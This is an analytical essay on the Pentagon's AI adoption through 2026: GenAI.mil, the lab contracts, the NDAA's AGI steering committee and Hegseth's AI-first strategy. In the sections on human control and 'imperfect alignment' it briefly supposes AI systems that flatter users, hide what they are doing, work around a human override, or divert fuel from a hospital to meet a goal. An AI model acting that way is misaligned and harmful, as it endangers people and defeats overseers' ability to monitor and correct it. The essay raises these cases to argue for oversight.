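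GenAI.mil grew quickly at first, reaching 1.1 million users by early February and 1.3 million by May. On September 22, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, put the total at 1.7 million and said about 500,000 people seemed to use generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day or so later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another official's higher figure. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the site, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

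Mazol compared GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users with the roughly 80,000 people using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. This comparison overstates the platform's effect. The Air Force's NIPRGPT alone eventually had far more than 80,000 users, so many people who logged in to GenAI.mil had probably used a military chatbot before. The figure of 500,000 near-daily users is more informative than the total, which includes people who logged in only once to follow Hegseth's order.

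Staff were also building agents. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research directorate, said they had made 100,000 in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By May the department claimed hundreds of thousands. Office workers can't build complex software at that rate, so most of these agents must be fairly simple, perhaps saved instructions for a weekly task. Vincent reports that one use of the military version of ChatGPT is filling out travel forms.

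Glassman's best example was a report to Congress by a team that had lost people. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could, and a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't name the report, and he said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. Still, finishing a long document on time with a smaller team saves labor, and Lima's contributors had asked for help with this kind of work in 2023.

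In September the CDAO's current chief, Cameron Stanley, worried that AI was "getting put into everything" faster than the department could find computing power to run it. He wanted models sized for each job to reduce costs. A planner who expected AGI soon might instead have asked for far more computing power, though Stanley may have wanted both.

### Did the labs change official thinking?

Officials shifted from talking about chatbots to talking about agents, which is the first evidence offered that the contracts changed what they expected. But they could have picked up the word without the contracts, because software companies were selling "agentic" products to every large customer that year.

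In June 2025 the Army also swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, giving them a way to advise Army leaders directly. They included Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer. The other two came from Meta and Palantir. The ceremony was three days before the CDAO announced OpenAI's award, too close for either to have led to the other. No public record shows what, if anything, the new officers told the Army about AGI.

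The contracts could most plausibly have influenced officials' forecasts by giving them access to the labs' plans. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI's new program for government customers offered custom models and information about what the company planned next. An official who tries an unreleased model, or learns what a lab expects to build within a year, has a good reason to revise a forecast. However, companies were already telling Captain Lugo's team about coming products in early 2024, so the contracts would mostly have deepened existing access.

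The amounts obligated are evidence against a large effect, since an organization that had come to expect AGI from these four labs would probably have obligated more than $2 million to each. The main uses are further evidence, because nobody needs to believe in AGI to use AI for travel forms and overdue reports. GenAI.mil mostly helps with paperwork, though Michael and Hegseth spoke of AI in grand terms at its launch, where Michael called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny".

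The change of administration makes the contracts' effect very hard to isolate. Between January and August 2025 the Pentagon got a new Secretary, a new head of research and a new chief of the CDAO, and the White House published an AI plan in July. The War Department (2025) presented GenAI.mil as a response to President Trump's demand for technological superiority. That explanation is plausible, though officials have an obvious reason to credit the President. New leaders who wanted faster adoption would have used more ambitious language about AI even without the contracts.

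The 2025 contracts can't have started the Pentagon's interest in frontier models, because the CDAO was already planning pilots with them in December 2024. It's more likely that this earlier interest led to the contracts.

It is harder to say how the contracts affected later strategy. The January 2026 strategy is much bolder than anything from 2023, and it followed the lab awards, but it also followed the change of leadership and a year in which subscribers could see the models improve. All of these would push officials in the same direction. Separating their effects would take evidence such as a planning document whose assumptions changed after a lab briefing, or a comparison between offices that worked closely with the labs and similar ones that did not. I know of no public evidence of either kind.

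Congress was not a party to the awards, but it wrote AGI into defense law in December 2025, five months after the last of them. AGI could therefore enter defense policy without going through the CDAO's contracts. The labs also lobby Congress, however, so the idea may not have arisen independently of them.

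## Congress orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the CDAO's awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), went to the Armed Services Committee. It had one cosponsor, a Democrat, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025). In an earlier package of AI bills, Rounds's defense proposal was a pilot program on software for running depots and shipyards, according to his *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*.

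A revised version of the AGI bill became law as section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The House passed the compromise text 312 to 112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on December 17, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Members were also voting on military pay, ships and hundreds of other items, so the margins are almost no evidence of what they thought of AGI. The wording of the provision is better evidence, especially where negotiators changed what Rounds had written.

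### What changed between the bill and the law

AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the final text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | S. 2604 (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
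| Co-chairs | Deputy Secretary of Defense and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Same |
| Members | 13 named officials, including the co-chairs, plus others the Secretary chooses | Same |
| Duties | Five, all about AGI | Six, four of which mention AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Report to Congress | January 31, 2027 | Same |
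| End date | December 31, 2027 | Same |

Besides the co-chairs, the committee includes the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget; and the head of the CDAO. The Under Secretary for Policy isn't on the list, which is odd because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires that official's approval before a weapon is developed and again before it is used. The Secretary could add the policy office under a clause that allows other representatives from the department. That clause doesn't cover the AI companies, the CIA or ODNI, so the committee would have to get their views in some other way.

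### The committee's duties

The committee's first duty has no counterpart in Rounds's bill. It must write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. Congress was asking for rules on systems that the Pentagon couldn't yet buy or test. The law doesn't say which date "existing" refers to. Some models on sale in December 2026 would already qualify if the date is December 2025, but none would if it is the day the committee finishes its policy.

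The second duty is to forecast. Rounds had asked for an analysis of the "current trajectory" of AI, but the final text requires the "forecasted trajectory" over "multiple time horizons" of technologies that could enable AGI. These include frontier models, agentic algorithms, new chip designs, neuromorphic computing (which imitates the structure of the brain), and world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change). The list omits AI that speeds up AI research, although the committee can add other technologies. In 2023 Craig Martell had defended a strategy without forecasts, and Congress has now ordered the department to make them. But the law doesn't specify how far ahead to look, so forecasts for one and three years ahead would comply.

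The committee must also assess rivals' technology, operations and doctrine. Rounds's bill assumed that adversaries had "the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", but the law refers to "any pursuit or development" of AGI, which leaves open whether China or anyone else is pursuing it. Separately, the committee must analyze the threat from enemies' use of advanced AI and develop options for countering it.

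In a March 2026 letter to Pete Hegseth, printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested how the committee might study China. He asked how well the United States could predict Chinese models' capabilities before their release, what patterns of power use, cooling or chip shipments might reveal a secret data center, and how China might sabotage American AI development. His most ambitious question was whether AI could become good enough at AI research to cause "rapid capability amplification", and whether that would give one side an enduring lead. This is the break in the trend that worried Hendrycks and his co-authors, and none of the Pentagon or intelligence papers from 2023 and 2024 had raised it so directly. The letter expresses only one senator's priorities, and the committee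 does not have to follow them.

Congress narrowed the committee's assignment on military effects. Rounds wanted an analysis of the "military applications and implications" of AGI. The law instead requires the committee to study the effects of integrating "advanced or general purpose" AI into the department's networks and systems, including those on training, doctrine, resources and future commanders. The models on GenAI.mil are already general-purpose AI, so the committee could meet this requirement by studying how chatbots and agents are changing staff work, without considering AI that could do most of the staff's work.

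The adoption strategy has the same loophole because it also covers "advanced or general purpose" AI without mentioning AGI. It must include measurable goals and the "broad resource requirements" for money, people and infrastructure. Rounds's version also asked the committee to consider purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees and public-private partnerships. Those tools would be useful to a government that wanted to help companies build AGI, as the US-China commission had proposed in 2024. Negotiators removed this list, but the committee could still recommend those tools.

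In exchange, the law has much more on human control. The bill asked only for "ethical and policy guardrails". The law adds technical guardrails and says that, "to the extent practical", they should maintain "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. The committee must also assess whether humans can override AI, and how its use will affect oversight of mission command, the practice in which a commander sets the aim and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. That practice is harder with an AI agent, which may miss unstated limits that a human officer would probably understand. For example, an agent told to keep a brigade fueled might divert fuel from a hospital.

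The order to study overrides comes closer to meeting the control test than anything in the 2023 strategy. But it doesn't amount to naming loss of control as a hazard, because people also need overrides for ordinary malfunctions. A careful committee would have to ask what happens if a system hides what it is doing or works around the override, which the law allows but does not require.

### AGI without a definition

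Section 1535 uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. The negotiators kept Rounds's definition of "innovation ecosystem" and added a cross-reference to the fiscal 2019 NDAA's definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover almost any software that learns from data. When the compromise text appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition of AGI from IBM.

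The definition that Congress dropped covered systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". It contrasted them with narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks in defined areas. "Most" is less demanding than IBM's "any task", and the limit to cognitive tasks left out robots and physical skill. The definition did not require an AI to act on its own, improve itself, or work fast or cheaply enough to be useful.

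The word "potential" would have caused the most disagreement. A lab could argue that a current model had the potential to match people once it had better tools and more computing power, and a skeptic could reply that the same was true of every model since GPT-4. The bill also didn't say whose intelligence a system had to match. A system might match an average adult at most cognitive tasks years before it matched a specialist at each one.

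Leaving out the definition of AGI harms some of the committee's duties more than others. The committee can write the policy on future systems without deciding whether a system is AGI, because the policy applies to any system more advanced than existing ones. Forecasting is harder without a shared definition. The Army's and Navy's representatives could agree on a date for AGI even if one means an AI that passes professional exams and the other means one that can run a research laboratory. Intelligence officers who have to watch for a rival's pursuit of AGI also need to know what they are looking for. Banks's questions mostly avoid this problem because they concern things people can measure, such as the gap in model performance or in the computing power used for training.

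The committee can adopt its own definition, and putting one at the front of its report would be sensible. Without a definition, Congress will have trouble telling later whether the forecast was right.

### Whether the committee exists

The Secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. In March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", but that may have meant only that Congress had ordered its creation. In his letter, Banks asked for a staff-level briefing on the department's plans for the committee within 60 days, or by early May.

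In *The NDAA*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material as of June 30 showing whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline or the committee had held its first meeting. Press coverage since then hasn't reported either. The law doesn't require the department to announce either event, so the committee could be meeting every quarter or not at all.

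The law lists the committee's members by office, and no public roster shows who attends. Steve Feinberg was Deputy Secretary when the act passed, which would make him a co-chair. Emil Michael would sit on the committee as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and Cameron Stanley as head of the CDAO.

On May 14, six weeks after the deadline, Stanley told a House subcommittee about his office's plans. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes the January strategy, the use of AI in operations against Iran, and a planned network of data centers, but doesn't mention the committee or AGI. The omission is weak evidence that the committee had not met, because the hearing was about science and technology programs and it wasn't Stanley's job to report on a committee led by his superiors. It is somewhat better evidence that planning for AGI wasn't among the things his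 office most wanted Congress to know about.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office". It said the office's mission would not change and existing programs would continue (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the rest of the federal government was also replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Hendrycks and his co-authors had reserved the term for AI far beyond human ability. If officials now use it for all AI, readers will not be able to tell from the term alone what the writers of a Pentagon document expect. The committee will need to state in its report which meaning it intends.

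The report is due on January 31, 2027. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. That part could include the Pentagon's first official public forecast of the path to AGI, unless the committee puts the forecast in the annex.

### Related orders on weapons, testing and theft

Earlier defense acts had given the Pentagon more familiar AI orders, such as reporting on autonomous weapons, which officials could carry out without any view on AGI. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing whenever the department changed its directive on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approved and deployed.

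Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act deals with the models the Pentagon already uses. It orders the department to create a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard method for assessing them and guidelines for buying future ones. The standards must cover performance, testing, security and the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department had to create the team by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 1, 2028, to assess the department's major AI systems.

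The steering committee expires on December 31, 2027, one day before the deadline for those first assessments. Officials will therefore have to write a policy for AI more advanced than any current system before the department has finished assessing the AI it already has. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the team's deadlines are long for a field in which companies release new frontier models many times a year. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon just 120 days to review how it buys advanced models, and it is unclear how that review fits with the team's guidelines.

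Section 1533 also defines major systems in a way that leaves out those where AGI would be most likely to appear first. A major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and cannot be used only for research or testing. An extremely capable model that 40 people used to plan cyberattacks would not qualify, even though a mistake by it could do far more damage than one by a travel-form assistant with thousands of users, which would qualify. The team must also write guidelines for models under consideration, which may cover some of these cases.

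Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments, according to Lawfare. Congress had put the center into law a year earlier. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* explains that the section comes from the yearly intelligence authorization act, which Congress attached to the NDAA as Division F. Christopher Wray had warned about stolen models in 2024, and sabotage is central to the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

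Guidance alone doesn't oblige a lab to spend money on guards or secure servers. Section 1513, which covers AI that the department adopts, has more force because its security standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts. But the standards won't bind labs that don't want Pentagon business, and those labs could also have models worth stealing. Neither section depends on AGI, since today's models are already valuable to thieves.

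### Arguments for and against the committee

In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts both the steering committee and the assessment team among its successes. ARI says it helped keep section 1533 in the final bill. It supports the committee on the grounds that the department should prepare for the risks of future AI before they arrive.

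Basumallik and colleagues make a more practical argument, based on how the Pentagon works. Programs compete fiercely for senior leaders' attention, and a subject with no deadline usually loses. A report to Congress gives AGI a deadline. The department has used similar committees to advance software modernization and autonomous systems. The members of this committee also control budgets and forces, so if they decided that AGI was likely by 2030, they could act on it.

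The same authors describe how the committee could fail. It has no staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members are busy and may send deputies, who could draft something Congress will accept and put off the difficult disagreements. Four two-hour meetings of the 13 named officials would provide about 100 hours of senior time, which is very little for a forecast of AI, a study of China, a policy and a strategy, unless other people do most of the work between meetings.

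Skeptics of AGI such as Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that Congress has asked for a plan without defining the term. I think they would be only partly right. The duties on human override, rivals' progress and resources would be worth carrying out for any AI much stronger than today's, whether or not people called it AGI. The objection is strongest against the forecast, where vague terms could hide the lack of an answer.

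The committee's lack of funding makes it weaker evidence of what Congress expects. Section 1535 easily passes the capability test because it names AGI, but it gives no date for AGI, describes no break in the trend, and commits only some officials' time. Lawmakers confident that AGI would arrive by 2030 would probably have asked for the report sooner and paid for analysts to write it.

The committee might still affect spending later. Its report goes to both the committees that write the defense spending bills and those that write the NDAA, and the Pentagon's comptroller is a member. By January 2027 it will be too late to shape much of the fiscal 2028 request, so fiscal 2029 is the first budget that its findings could significantly affect. Congress assigned the committee no work for the 11 months between its report and its end date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that members of Congress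 use letters, hearings and briefings to make sure the committee spends those months putting its findings into practice.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The fiscal 2027 NDAA could change the committee's position, but Congress hadn't finished it by November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on June 15, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), and the House passed its own in July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate text by its bill number.

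The main AI proposals in the House subcommittee's draft are about managing current systems. One would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Another would speed up the approval of new models for platforms like GenAI.mil, and a third would update the policy on autonomous weapons. The draft's summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* doesn't mention AGI.

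Two House members from North Carolina proposed amendments on advanced AI. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mrs. Foushee*, Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, proposed a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, including risks from different levels of autonomy. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the head of the CDAO. A member who files an amendment is only asking the Rules Committee to allow a vote on it, and Foushee's was number 1143, so most of the filed amendments had little chance. They show what individual members wanted rather than the view of the House.

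Harrigan's plan is much more detailed than section 1535. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Harrigan* (2026) would have the initiative run war games about AGI emergencies, plan responses to them with the labs, and work out how to protect models from theft. A dedicated group would track China's progress toward AGI. The CDAO would have a year to plan how to work its findings into the military's contingency plans. The initiative would also study whether the Pentagon should have its own secure AGI project, a cautious version of the "Manhattan Project" idea.

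The amendment would define AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion, autonomy, research and self-improvement. This definition is aimed at people who worry about security. It requires expert performance, drops the troublesome word "potential", and concentrates on abilities that could do serious harm or speed up AI development. An AI that met it might still be bad at many ordinary office jobs. The CDAO would then have to divide AGI into tiers, so that officials could plan for an AI that became expert at hacking before it became expert at biology.

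Harrigan also tried to solve the staffing problem. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff could spend at least 90 days at a time working at leading labs. But the initiative would have a lower-ranking leader, with the head of the CDAO replacing the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman. Like section 1535, the amendment names no sum for any of this work.

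## The January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" military

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after President Trump signed the law ordering the Pentagon to plan for AGI, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's new AI strategy. The six-page memo mentions neither AGI nor the committee Congress had just created to study it. Its tracking number ends in 25, while those of two companion memos with the same date end in 26. Staff therefore probably opened the file in 2025 and may have written most of the strategy before the law passed.

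Hegseth announced the strategy on January 12 at Starbase, the SpaceX launch site in Texas. Elon Musk welcomed the audience, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Musk's company xAI was one of the four labs the CDAO had hired in 2025. The strategy's goal was an "AI-first" fighting force. The CDAO had called for an "AI-first enterprise" the previous August, but Hegseth added deadlines and warned that military exercises without meaningful AI could lose funding.

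### Seven projects and a board to clear the way

Most of the strategy depends on seven pace-setting projects, which are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should move.

| Project | Area | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite combat units with technologists to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
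| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Build AI-enabled simulations faster and feed their results into development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrence postures with "dynamic pressure" whose results officials can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million staff the leading AI models at every classification level |
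| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents that do office work |

Project Grant is the hardest to picture because Hegseth described it in a single sentence. It may involve using AI to vary patrols or exercises near a rival and measure how the rival responds. Ender's Foundry is presumably named after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy wins a real war that he believes is a simulation.

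Each project has one leader and a sponsoring organization. The leaders report monthly to the Deputy Secretary and to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Each system's future users had to demonstrate it within six months, by July 9. Every armed service, combatant command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The CDAO would rank those by speed and impact.

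The other orders were meant to remove obstacles to the projects. Components had to send the CDAO current catalogs of their data within 30 days. The CDAO could order the release of any department data to cleared staff with a valid purpose, and an office that refused had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. The 2023 strategy had also called for data to move freely, but it left each component to decide how.

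Michael was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. For example, if one agency had approved a piece of software and another insisted on repeating the whole security review, the board could cancel the repeat as long as only department policy required it. Hegseth's list of obstacles covers data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He wanted officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

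He also required the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing future models. The same memo required AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language, which became the center of a dispute with Anthropic.

The two companion memos reorganized the offices that would do this work. The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and replaced three innovation councils with one group that he would chair. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) came from the Deputy Secretary's office. It split Advana, the department's main data and analytics program, into three teams, one of which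 would build a War Data Platform to give AI agents standard access to data. Much of that memo is about passing a financial audit in fiscal 2028. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the three memos as one coordinated program.

Early reactions were fairly positive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, experts said the changes could provide the structure the military needed to bring in new technology. Jacob Glassman, who works for Michael, called the innovation memo a "godsend" because it had made the department "very focused", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *‘Godsend’ Memo Streamlines Innovation at War Department*.

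### Steep progress and no destination

In his first paragraph, Hegseth predicted that AI-enabled warfare and AI-enabled development of military capabilities "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Military writers commonly use "character" for the side of war that changes with technology, as it did with the tank and the airplane. The forecast therefore puts AI on a par with those technologies, but it doesn't imply effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

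Hegseth also assumed that AI would keep improving rapidly. He said that commercial innovation was moving at an "accelerating pace", that frontier models were "becoming smarter and more robust every day", and that the Pentagon could not work with models that were "months or years old". The 2023 strategy made no claim this definite about the speed of AI research.

The strategy does not say what the models would eventually be able to do. Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", but someone who expected AGI to settle the contest would more likely have described an end to the race. The innovation memo similarly warns against a "gizmo culture" and states that "no wonder-weapon by itself creates advantage", because skilled operators have to find good uses for new tools. This reasoning resembles the case for putting adoption first and differs greatly from RAND's worry that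 AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Hegseth criticized the department's old approach in a speech for assuming that "technology moves in a linear way". He was objecting to a procedure, described in the Department of War memo on innovation, that sends every technology through fixed stages "as if technology matured on a predictable conveyor belt". Although his remark sounds like it is about exponential growth, this objection doesn't require any view on how fast AI will improve.

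On the last page, Hegseth told units to imagine how they would have designed their work "if current AI technology existed" at the time, and then to rebuild it that way rather than just add AI to what they already did. A supply office, for example, might ask whether agents could handle routine orders without forms, instead of asking how a chatbot could speed up the forms. Researchers who stress adoption say that organizations get most of the benefit from a new technology only after they make changes like these.

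The word "current" is odd, though, in a strategy written on the assumption that models improve every day. A unit that spent a year redesigning its work around the AI of January 2026 would end up with a process suited to models it had already replaced under the 30-day rule. That would hardly matter if the new models were only somewhat better at the same tasks, but much of the redesign would be wasted if they could do the whole job. Hegseth might have answered that a unit learns more from working with real tools than from guessing at future ones, and that it can always redesign again. That answer is reasonable for office work but weaker for ships, buildings and careers, which take years to change.

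### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", which has two very different meanings here.

In AI research, an aligned system is one that pursues the goals its developers or operators intend. Imperfect alignment would then range from a chatbot that flatters its users to an agent that hides what it is doing. On this reading, the sentence means that commanders should accept some risk of such faults to keep up with rivals.

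In Pentagon documents, "alignment" usually means agreement among offices. The memo on Advana calls for "data strategy and technical priority alignment", and the innovation memo directs Michael to "align innovation organizations" around useful results. If Hegseth used the word in this sense, he was telling his subordinates not to wait until everybody agreed. The neighboring sentences support this reading, since they are about learning speed, adoption rates and how quickly projects deploy.

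I lean slightly toward the technical meaning. The phrase "imperfect alignment" is familiar to people who build AI, and officials who work closely with the labs would know how it sounds in a document about frontier models. But the drafters could easily have meant both, or liked the phrase without thinking much about it.

The claim is easy to defend if it is about offices, because moving before everyone agrees may lead to duplicated work and some incompatible software, which are tolerable in a race. If it is about AI systems, whether it is true depends on the system. A badly aligned assistant for travel forms does little harm, but an agent that helps choose targets could do a great deal, and the harm grows as the agent becomes more capable and officers check less of its work. The strategy predicts that models will improve quickly, so a tradeoff that made sense in January 2026 might not make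 sense two years later, but Hegseth included no provision for revisiting it.

Five months later, the President's own order took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is very close to the technical meaning of alignment, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the order as requiring both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. If Hegseth did mean AI systems, his sentence is hard to reconcile with the order, which required him to bring the department's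 policies into line with it.

### The five tests, and the 2023 strategy

The strategy fails the capability test, though Open Arsenal comes close. Cutting a two-year weapons project to ten hours would make it about 1,750 times faster. For a cyberweapon or a new setting on a radar jammer, that may not have required much more than the AI of early 2026. For a missile, it would require an AI far better at engineering than any available then, and a factory that could work at the same speed. Hegseth didn't say which kind of weapon he meant, so "hours not years" is better read as a slogan than as a description of AI capability.

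The January 2026 strategy gives a time frame, "over the next decade," which the 2023 strategy lacked. That time frame applies to AI's effects on warfare, not to what AI will be able to do.

The January 2026 strategy is about the same as the 2023 strategy on whether AI progress will break from its existing trend. An "accelerating pace" suggests a steeper rise than the earlier strategy's undefined "nonlinear evolution", but progress could already be accelerating. Hegseth expected AI to help develop military capabilities but did not raise the possibility that it could speed up AI research.

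The strategy's commitments don't depend on AGI. The strategy promises "substantial resources" for computing power without naming a sum, and data centers and clean data are useful with today's models. The 30-day rule would be pointless if the models stopped improving, so the department is planning for continued fast progress, though it would lose little if that expectation turned out wrong.

Whether the strategy passes the control test depends on its ambiguous sentence about alignment. Even if "alignment" is meant in the technical sense, the strategy doesn't pass, because the sentence treats misaligned AI as a risk worth taking and doesn't say what the worst case would be or who should watch for it.

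Hegseth's memo therefore belongs near the upper end of the documents that expect fast but open-ended progress. To count as expecting transformation, the strategy would need to specify an effect that ordinary military inventions don't have. The radio and the submarine also changed the character of military affairs, but neither did most human mental work or remade the world economy. The strategy's combination of a sweeping effect and a date does give some reason to classify it as expecting transformation, and Annett and Giordano come close to that reading when they say it makes AI "a central pillar of national power". The strategy also refers to a classified annex that it says contains special initiatives, and the annex could include a forecast.

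In some respects the 2026 strategy differs less from its 2023 predecessor than its tone suggests. Both rely on private companies for the important advances and prefer quick trials to long plans. The 2023 strategy even called for deployment in hours or days, faster than the 30 days in the 2026 strategy, but it set no deadline for reaching that speed and made nobody accountable for failing to reach it.

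The larger change is in the main danger, which shifted from adopting AI badly in 2023 to adopting it late by 2026. The Department of the Air Force summarizes the aim of the 2023 strategy as a better environment for "rapid, well-informed decisions", and Responsible AI sat at the top of that strategy's pyramid. Hegseth kept the term but redefined it, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". His main concerns were ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on their use.

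### Faster adoption, or preparation for something bigger

The strategy arguably just aims to get a useful tool into service faster. Its projects mostly speed up things militaries already do, such as planning, simulation, targeting and paperwork. Units are to redesign their work around AI that already exists. Hegseth wanted success measured by how often people use a system, how quickly it deploys and how it affects the mission. The companion memos deal with organizational structure and audits, which would need fixing at any time.

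The other reading is that Hegseth's advisers expected rapid progress and chose not to predict where it would lead. They would then want new models within weeks, systems with swappable components, and funding tied to results, all of which the strategy orders. Its section on competition calls innovation "dynamic and unpredictable", which is a good reason to invest in speed rather than forecasting. Craig Martell had defended the 2023 strategy in much the same way.

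I find the second reading somewhat more convincing for the 30-day rule and the first more convincing for nearly everything else. A department preparing for very steep progress would also need to ask what should happen if a new model were much more capable than the last, including who decides whether it may run agents on a classified network and whether the 30-day clock stops in the meantime. Hegseth left these questions open, and an organization that expected each model to be a modest improvement would have little reason to ask them.

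### Results to December 2026

The first demonstrations were due in July. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry (2026) reported in August, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that the department had missed the deadline and made no statement about the status of the projects. They don't explain how they know, and the strategy required reports to senior officials, not to the public, so some teams could have held demonstrations in private. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, had also been in daily use since December 2025, so the criticism doesn't apply equally to all of them. But the department had given outsiders no results to judge for the warfighting and intelligence projects.

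The department appears to have missed the 30-day target badly in the cases that can be checked. In his January speech Hegseth said it would put Grok and Gemini on all its classified and unclassified networks that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. Even GenAI.mil did not get Grok until August 31. ChatGPT was added the same day, 203 days after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it. An official told Vincent that day that the department was "moving at wartime speed". In July the CDAO's chief, Cameron Stanley, had still been planning to add models and extend the platform to higher classification levels, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

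These delays measure how long it took to add a new supplier to the platform, which is the slow part, so they don't directly test the 30-day rule. An existing supplier's later models could arrive much faster. A proper check would compare each Gemini model's release date with the date it reached military users, but officials have publicized the platform's user numbers far more than the age of its models.

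The 30-day target is ambitious because security approvals are slow. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months through the ordinary process. They cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which none reported getting an authorization in under six months. Hegseth had ordered offices to accept one another's approvals, but Kane and Chaudhry write that offices often still repeat the whole review.

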